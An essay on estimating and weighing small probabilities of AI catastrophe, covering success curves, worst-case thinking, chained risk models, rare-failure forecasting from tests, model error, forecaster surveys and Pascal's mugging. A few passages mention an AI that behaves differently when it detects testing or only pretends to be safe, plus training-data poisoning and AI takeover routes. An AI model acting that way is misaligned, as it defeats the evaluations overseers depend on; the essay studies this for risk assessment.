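Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the progress people have made minus the difficulty of the problem. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at 1% or 99%. A little extra progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds as it does at 1% or 99%.

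In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a project with odds of a million to one against it. Advice that makes its odds five times better raises its chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would raise another project's chance from 15% to 47%.

A planner also has to consider how likely each case is. Suppose the problem is either easy, with a 1% chance of disaster, or hard, with a 50% chance, and a planner can direct effort at one or the other. Effort aimed at the hard case does more good if that case is more than about 4% likely, since 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 is slightly more than 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.99. If the hard case is only 0.1% likely, effort aimed at it does about one-fortieth as much good as effort aimed at the easy one. So the argument supports preparing for cases somewhat worse than expected, but not for every remote possibility.

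The same argument implies that pessimists, such as MIRI's research leaders, who expect extinction unless governments act aggressively, should work on cases that are better than they expect. But no one knows whether success follows this curve. Steep progress might need a breakthrough that a little extra effort wouldn't bring closer. And if everyone works on the cases with even odds, extra effort may achieve more on a neglected case elsewhere.

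### Small failures and optimistic plans

One of Shlegeris's examples is a terrorist who joins the team that labels an AI's training data and corrupts the data. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he suspects there are perhaps a hundred equally plausible scenarios. If the hundred scenarios are independent and each has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63%, as it was for the AI with a hundred ways to take control. Even if each has only a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.5%.

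If a hundred possible failures are independent and each has a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Eliminating one failure lowers that only to 63.0%, while making all hundred ten times rarer lowers it to 9.5%. Checking everyone who has access to the training data might make a whole family of scenarios that much rarer. If all hundred failures would happen together or not at all, the total risk would be 1%.

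Greenblatt added to the list that people tend to be too optimistic. This justifies correcting an estimate, but seldom assuming the worst case. If a developer's safeguards have usually taken one and a half times as long as planned, the developer should change an 18-month estimate to 27 months rather than assume the safeguards will never be ready.

Listing more dangers may not make planners less optimistic. In *Imagining Threats*, Schneier discusses a paper by Magne Jørgensen about software projects, most of which have overly optimistic plans. According to the paper's title, more risk analysis can lead to increased over-optimism and over-confidence. A planner who has just listed many possible failures may feel that the risks are under control.

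### Imagination in place of analysis

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010) that worst-case thinking replaces thinking with imagination and treats the worst imaginable outcome as if it were certain. It also ignores the costs and risks of precautions. When volcanic ash from Iceland drifted over Europe, planes that flew might have crashed, but grounding them might have kept transplant organs from arriving in time. Either choice has a worst case, so imagining one isn't enough to decide between them.

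Schneier adds that worst-case thinking misplaces the burden of proof by requiring the supporter of an action to prove that disaster is impossible. It also rewards ignorance, since the less people know, the more they can imagine. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book about AI, makes the related argument that the book offers no theory that data could refute.

*Nightmare Scenario* (Evans, 2012) gives the "1% doctrine" attributed to the American vice president Dick Cheney as a clear case of assuming the worst. The doctrine was to respond to a 1% chance of some catastrophes as if they were certain to happen. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. If the loss is certain, the precaution is well worth buying. If the chance of the loss is 1%, the precaution saves only $10 million on average, which is less than it costs.

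Schneier's criticism is strongest against people who treat a frightening story as a forecast. It is weaker against the cryptographers, who don't claim that anyone is listening and whose method, once it exists, takes little effort to use. Yudkowsky, who borrowed the phrase "security mindset" from Schneier, also accepts that security requires large sacrifices. In his second dialogue, a security expert remarks that OpenBSD, an operating system built to be secure, can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does. The expert adds that for software that can't hurt anyone or lose anything valuable, fixing faults as they appear is probably the better use of resources.

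A real adversary doesn't justify assuming the worst about everything, because adversaries differ in how many actions they can examine. In the example with one disastrous action in a million, a hostile group that can examine only 1,000 actions has the same 0.1% chance of finding one as a system acting at random. Terrorists have few people and little money, so they are often closer to this group than to an AI that can examine ten million actions. Planners can use the capability profile to decide how large a search to plan for, and revise that figure when the system gets faster or someone runs more copies of it.

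## Estimating a small probability

A planner who decides against assuming the worst needs to estimate how likely the harm is. Planners can't calculate this from a count of past AI catastrophes, so they have to base the estimate on similar events, the steps that lead to the harm, tests of the system, or people's judgement. An estimate from any of these sources can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Common mistakes are treating related events as independent and extending a pattern far beyond the data.

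### Extending a record of past events

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers. This works because accidents are common and driving conditions next year will be much like last year's. A planner estimating the chance of something that has never happened has to extrapolate from a record of smaller events.

The physicist titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses terrorism to show how badly extrapolation can fail. Researchers had compiled data on over 13,000 attacks from a fifty-year period and found that the chance of an attack killing at least x people falls as a power of x. This pattern held over three powers of ten in the number of deaths. Extending it by another seven, to the whole human population, gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction in the next fifty years.

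titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. If the line curved slightly downwards, the answer would be at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also varied a lot over the fifty years, with an exponent between 1.5 and 3. Over seven powers of ten, raising the exponent by just one makes the answer ten million times smaller.

The risk from asteroids is much easier to estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which they can use to work out how often large ones happen. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to ruin farming worldwide. But nobody has data on whether people would manage to deflect an asteroid that large. For AI, a record of past deaths would be short and would cover today's systems rather than the ones people worry about.

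### Multiplying the steps

A planner with a threat model can estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply the results. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver did this for Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Since 0.5^6 is 1.6%, he put Trump's chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

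titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the connections between the stages. Whatever gets a candidate through the early votes probably helps in the later ones too. By the sixth stage, a candidate who has survived five is no longer the candidate people doubted at the start, so 50% may be far too low.

Joe Carlsmith built a six-step model of AI catastrophe. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay by a health economist, used a version of it to survey 42 people interested in the subject.

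| Step, given that the earlier ones have happened | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Once AGI exists, people have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% |
| AI that shares its developers' aims is much harder to build than AI that only seems attractive to use | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
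| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe for humans | 87.2% |

The product of these averages is 18.7%. The essay then reports 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms, was 1.6%.

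Suppose a chain has two steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and a planner thinks both values equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 25%. But the four possible combinations give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, while their median and geometric mean are both 9%. A low probability at either step makes the whole chain improbable, even if the other step is likely.

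The essay presents 1.6% as the community's best guess, but this seems to be the wrong number for deciding how much to spend on prevention. If a hundred planners each faced a separate two-step danger like this one, about 25 of them would suffer the disaster, not 9, so expected value should be calculated from the mean. The essay argues more convincingly for spending more to find out whether the risk is high or low. In the two-step example, learning that one step has a probability of 10% cuts the overall risk from 25% to 5%, and learning that it is 90% raises the risk to 45%.

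The essay also acknowledges that its method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If the probabilities of the two steps are always both high or both low, the possible results are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain. The simulation removed any such correlation by combining different people's answers at random. It also treated the spread of opinion among 42 people as if it were the spread of possible worlds.

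### When tests find no failures

If n independent tests each have a probability p of revealing a failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

A thousand tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. Three million put it at one in a million. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day could still fail a thousand times a day. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody would recognise a failure. A thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test. If a model can tell when people are testing it, the absence of failures in tests may be no evidence of how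 it behaves in real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test. The team, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer instead of recording only whether it did. That probability may be tiny but above zero for a query that the model seems always to refuse. They then measured how the risk from the most dangerous query grows with the number of queries, and found that it roughly follows

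−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

where p(n) is the probability that the riskiest of n queries produces the harmful answer. They fitted the constants c and k to the ten riskiest queries in each test.

For example, if p is one in a million for the riskiest of 100 queries and one in a thousand for the riskiest of 1,000, then −ln p has halved. Each further tenfold increase in queries halves it again, which is the same as taking the square root of p. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then succeed about 3% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 18%. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

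Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

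These are good results for a difficult problem, but the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests and drew their queries from the same source. Real users change their approach when it fails. Forecasts can also miss a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied this kind of forecast to toxic prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, and the forecasts underestimated the highest risk in deployment for all eleven models.

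Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make failures more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily. They used samples from the altered model to estimate how often the original would give such answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. By the 3/n rule, 500 ordinary samples without a failure would only put the rate below 0.6%.

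The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, wants to estimate the risk without having to find a failure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI that does something catastrophic only when twenty internal features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. If a single cause switches on all twenty, the probability is 1%, so the assumption of independence matters enormously, as it did for Trump's six stages.

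The Center hopes to use such estimates to catch an AI that only pretends to be safe. Even an AI that pretended very well would occasionally mistake a test for a real situation, so its chance of doing something catastrophic in a test would be far higher than a harmless system's. A very rough estimate could therefore be enough to distinguish the two.

So far, the Center's methods haven't outperformed importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found this with small models, although both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. In this range, importance sampling often estimated zero because it never found an input that caused the event, while the best earlier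 method based on internal activity tended to overestimate the probability.

Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a chance of one in a billion is nine chances of one in ten multiplied together. It was usually more accurate than the overestimating method, but did worse when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. A planner who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might therefore prefer the overestimating method. The rare event in these experiments was a small model producing one particular token, which is far from estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

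All of these estimates also depend on what people ask the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would consume extreme amounts of resources and found that the estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. A developer who opens a model to a new group of users needs a new estimate even if the model stays the same.

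### The chance that the argument is wrong

A report may conclude that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

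The last term is the contribution of model error, the chance that the argument or calculation behind an estimate is itself wrong. Suppose the argument gives one in a billion, has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if it were flawed. Then

P(X) = 10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−4 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7

This is about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so refining the argument until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total.

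The chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors also occur where the stakes are high and the science is good. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

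Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. They put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

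The argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not already destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. But if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw didn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

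P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their own example, which makes the total one in a million instead of one in ten million. Neither total is a measurement, and the formula is more useful to a planner as a reason to distrust any tiny probability that rests on a single argument. The Los Alamos physicists were right to allow for the possibility that the atmosphere could ignite in a way they hadn't analysed.

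Allowing for error raises an estimate of one in a billion even if the true risk is just as likely to be lower as higher, because it can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. The same correction lowers confident predictions of disaster. If an argument gives a 95% chance of catastrophe, has a 30% chance of being flawed, and would leave a 10% risk if it were, the total is about 70%.

Ord and colleagues argue that the correction doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

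The best remedy is another argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a later and more powerful machine, gave several reasons why microscopic black holes wouldn't consume the Earth. Physicists expect them to evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones without doing harm. If that reasoning also failed, any black hole that could grow quickly enough to matter would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and those chances are independent, both will be flawed only one time in a million, though arguments from the same team using the same data are unlikely to be that independent.

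### What forecasters thought in 2022

When records, models and tests are not enough to estimate a probability, planners can ask people for forecasts. The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people skilled at predicting events such as elections and wars. Over several months, they made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds, and those who succeeded received money. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

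The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

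The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the experts also disagreed widely among themselves. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

How a question is asked can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave participants examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than in the first survey.

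titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to whatever numbers they have in mind. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 100, and examples of rare events suggest millions. At least one of the public's two answers has to be wildly wrong. Experts who have thought about the question for years may be harder to sway, but they too usually answer in percentages.

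Trying to be modest can also lead to errors. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have an enormous eruption in the next fifty years, because a lower number would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. Knowing little about an event is a poor reason to give it a 1 in 20 chance.

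### Whether anyone can check the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say a government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and the usual ways of justifying a probability aren't available here. Extinction from AI resembles nothing in the historical record, and there is no theory of AI comparable to the physics used to predict asteroid impacts.

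A good record doesn't always make an unexplained forecast credible. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that you can't tell from an ordinary record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts each would have to make before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

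The number of forecasts needed to tell the two forecasters apart depends on the scoring rule. The estimate is about a hundred million for the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and about a trillion for the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The forecasters differ on only 1% of the events, and only slightly on those, so with fewer forecasts luck can outweigh the difference between them.

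These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, they would get identical scores for every event with a true probability above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions would then be enough with either scoring rule, or about 1,000 if all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%. A planner could therefore catch someone who exaggerates small risks, but would need a large collection of rare events that resemble AI catastrophes, and nobody has one.

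Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates of the risk to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons the risk might be underestimated, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

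Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making a forecast, but a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a commenter on their essay asked how they could know this given so much uncertainty. Words such as "negligible" and "unlikely" mean very different things to different people. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree and what would change their minds.

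Numbers also make contradictions easier to find. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also think there is a 1% chance that an AI cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because 1% multiplied by one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. If they had only said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make them "more worried", the contradiction would have been harder to notice.

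This is a good reason to write estimates down, but consistent numbers can still be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about what a government may impose on people who disagree, and they accept that forecasts might help companies. A developer choosing between two safeguards can use a rough estimate without convincing every reasonable person. A government that bans some kind of AI needs a better justification than the median of a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer government policies that help across a wide range of estimates.

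Another commenter on the essay noted that people who forecast AI catastrophe don't make clear how much effort they assume will go into preventing it. Someone might give a low probability because they expect developers to take strong precautions. If developers then relax because the number is low, the number no longer applies. A planner therefore needs at least two estimates, one with the proposed safeguard and one without it.

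### What a good record can establish

Forecasters have a useful record on political events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Newspapers were still publishing confident predictions that it wouldn't happen. One success proves little, but forecasters make many such predictions, so other people can check whether events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

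Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI milestones can become trustworthy in a similar way if the question is clear. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they consider a poor guide even to whether AI will replace workers. Altman's 2023 prediction about "superhuman persuasion" has the same problem, because whether it has come true depends on what the phrase means.

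A forecaster's excellent record on clear milestones is only weak evidence that their forecasts of catastrophes are accurate. Milestone questions often concern events with a fair chance of happening, so a few dozen answers can be enough to identify a bad forecaster. For rare events, the 3/n rule applies to forecasts as well as to software. If a forecaster gave each of 1,000 independent disasters a one-in-a-thousand chance and none happened, the true average probability could be as high as 3 in 1,000 or as low as one in a billion.

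Forecasting milestones also tests someone's understanding of only part of the chain that leads to a catastrophe. Someone who correctly predicts when AI will pass a difficult exam has shown some understanding of how quickly AI improves, but not of whether companies will notice a dangerous system or whether anyone could stop it. In the survey of Carlsmith's steps, the 14 self-described experts were close to the overall average on most steps, but differed greatly on whether a misbehaving AI's power would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone. The experts gave this step 76%, and the whole group gave it 57%. Two forecasters could agree about every benchmark for the next ten years and still disagree widely about this step.

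## How much weight a small probability should carry

A planner with an estimate, however rough, still has to decide how much weight to give it. People react to the same number very differently. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They thought a real optimist's number would be about a thousand times lower.

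Four rules for turning probabilities into priorities have serious defenders. A planner can maximise expected value, ignore probabilities below a cut-off, take precautions against catastrophe when certain conditions hold, or choose policies that help across the whole range of credible estimates. These rules mostly lead to the same everyday decisions, but they lead to different ones when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous.

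### Expected value and the mugger

Someone who maximises expected value considers a one in a thousand chance of 1,000 deaths as bad as one certain death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls a more general version, expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. That theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which doesn't have to double when the amount of good doubles.

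The usual defence of maximizing expected value is that it works well in the long run, because wins and losses average out over many gambles. A planner may face a particular gamble only once, but Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that each decision belongs to a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse people, considering the whole series, would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. *Expected Utility Maximization* accepts that this can mean choosing an option that will predictably lose. People already make such choices when they buy fire extinguishers, most of which never put out a fire, and few regret the purchase.

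*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a case where the rule looks much worse. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal gives the promise a one in a thousand chance if the mugger offers ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance if he offers 2,000 times. So the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16.

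The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers him 10^18 extra happy days. With a 10^−16 probability that the mugger delivers, the expected gain is 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal can't find a mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Pascal's mistake may have been to accept the same probability for every promise the mugger could make. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses the philosopher Richard Chappell's view that Pascal should believe the mugger less as the promise grows. If a promise ten times larger is at most a tenth as likely to come true, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer.

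This doesn't help when the chances are known. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra flip. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected value should therefore pay any price to play, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

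The problem can also arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and supports the request with plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

### Fanaticism and the price of avoiding it

Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the general view behind Pascal's choice. On this view, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some larger value V such that a chance ε of getting V is better than getting v for sure. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough. If v is one life and ε is one in a trillion, V has to be more than a trillion lives.

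*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the view and tests it on a hard case. A donor can spend $2,000 on malaria bednets, which would certainly prevent one death, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic kind of matter that will be common in the far future. The research donation has a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10^100, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition favours the bednets, but he argues that the research is better.

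He gives little weight to intuitions about small probabilities, because people are bad at judging such probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to stranger conclusions than accepting it. Suppose a donor would pass up saving one life for certain to take a one in a trillion chance of saving enough people, but wouldn't pass up saving 1,000 lives for certain at those odds, however many people the gamble might save. Multiplying the lives at stake in both options by 1,000 then reverses the donor's choice, although the two cases have the same structure. Suppose instead that the donor refuses the gamble at every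 scale. Then, somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty, there are two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, where no benefit at the lower probability can outweigh even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every theory of how to weigh small probabilities has some implausible consequence. In its example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each swap looks excellent because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a less than one in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies that night.

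There are three ways to respond. On a "reckless" theory, every swap is worth making. On a "timid" theory, there is some point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The third option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

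One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, so that making a prize larger eventually adds little value. But if enough wonderful things had happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world would already be near the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today would hardly matter. Limits are even harder to defend for harms, which are what a planner worries about. Beckstead and Thomas don't think extra years of a bad life become less bad as they add up.

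Reckless theories also have problems. They rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite reward, and they conflict with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. Barrett argues in *In Defence of Moderation* that some of the fanatics' arguments count only against poor versions of the moderate view, while others raise problems that fanatics also face.

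Planners don't have to settle this debate. But all of the rules have bizarre implications in some extreme cases, so one such implication isn't enough to dismiss a rule.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero and then maximising expected value over the remaining outcomes. Under this rule, Pascal would not give his wallet to a mugger who promises a vast but extremely unlikely reward. Monton's reason, which Rethink Priorities quotes, is that "one only lives once". Suppose someone can either take 990 for certain or make a bet with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a million and otherwise lose 10. The bet has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose.

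Wilkinson grants that this makes sense for choices about one's own life. But the fate of the world depends on the decisions of very many people, and over that many decisions the rare wins do happen.

Defenders of cut-offs disagree about where to put them. According to *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, a risk that sensible people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure.

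The effect of any fixed cut-off also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten more years of life is large, but those years could go in billions of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas describe a fix that ignores only the most extreme outcomes at either end, taken together. Cibinel (2023) argues that this and every other precise version leads either to verdicts like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

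Chappell's objection is more relevant to a planner's work. In his example, an asteroid is going to kill everyone, and a billion people can each fire a missile with a one in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all ignore chances below one in 100 million, nobody fires, even though the chance of deflecting the asteroid would be about 63% if everyone did. A planner can avoid this mistake by applying the cut-off to the whole programme instead of to each contribution, though it isn't always obvious what counts as the whole programme.

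Rethink Priorities proposes a more limited rule, which keeps small probabilities in the calculation when they are known, as at a well-run roulette table. People may leave out small probabilities that only reflect vague doubt about how the world works, once the evidence is too coarse to tell one tiny probability from another. The cut-off therefore depends on the evidence and changes as the evidence improves.

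Rounding vague doubts down to zero is easier to defend than using a fixed cutoff, but it does not explain why they should be rounded down rather than up. A tiny estimate that depends on a single argument is usually too low, because the argument may be wrong. Rounding down is most reasonable when nobody has any evidence that the danger exists.

### Precaution under stated conditions

Under a precautionary rule, planners guard against a catastrophe even if they can't say how likely it is. The law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of this rule gives no guidance because every option carries risks, as with the volcanic ash. He defended a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability regulators can't estimate, and wanted them to consider the cost of the precautions.

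In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner argues that planners should choose the option with the least bad worst case when three conditions hold, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls: planners have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the outcome they can guarantee, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. Gardiner adds that the bad outcomes must be realistic, which excludes threats like those of Pascal's mugger, who claims to have magic powers.

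Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds two checks on precautions. Planners shouldn't take a precaution if the harm it might cause would rule it out under the precautionary principle, and they should prefer the less costly of two precautions that pass this test.

For AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, while the lack of reliable probabilities is much easier to show. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would lose a great deal if development stopped, so Gardiner's rule doesn't clearly support stopping. It gives much stronger support to requiring tests before models are released, because testing delays the benefits by only weeks or months.

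Deciding what counts as "realistic" or "unacceptable" takes judgement, and a change in either judgement can abruptly change the resulting advice. Defenders of the rule would say that making these judgements openly is better than hiding them inside an invented probability. The rule applies only when all the conditions hold, unlike the worst-case assumptions that engineers and cryptographers make.

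### The opposite possibility

In *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a test for possibilities with no evidence behind them. When somebody objects to a technology because it might conceivably cause a disaster, the planner asks whether the same kind of reasoning also supports an opposite effect. If it does, neither possibility is a reason to act.

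It is as easy to imagine a very capable AI warning people who were about to run a physics experiment that would destroy the Earth as it is to imagine the AI proposing one. Both stories come from imagination alone, so they cancel out, as the risks of dropping a pencil did, and the second is not a good objection to building the AI. Philosophers have answered the mugger in a similar way, since for all Pascal knows some other being will reward him enormously for keeping his wallet.

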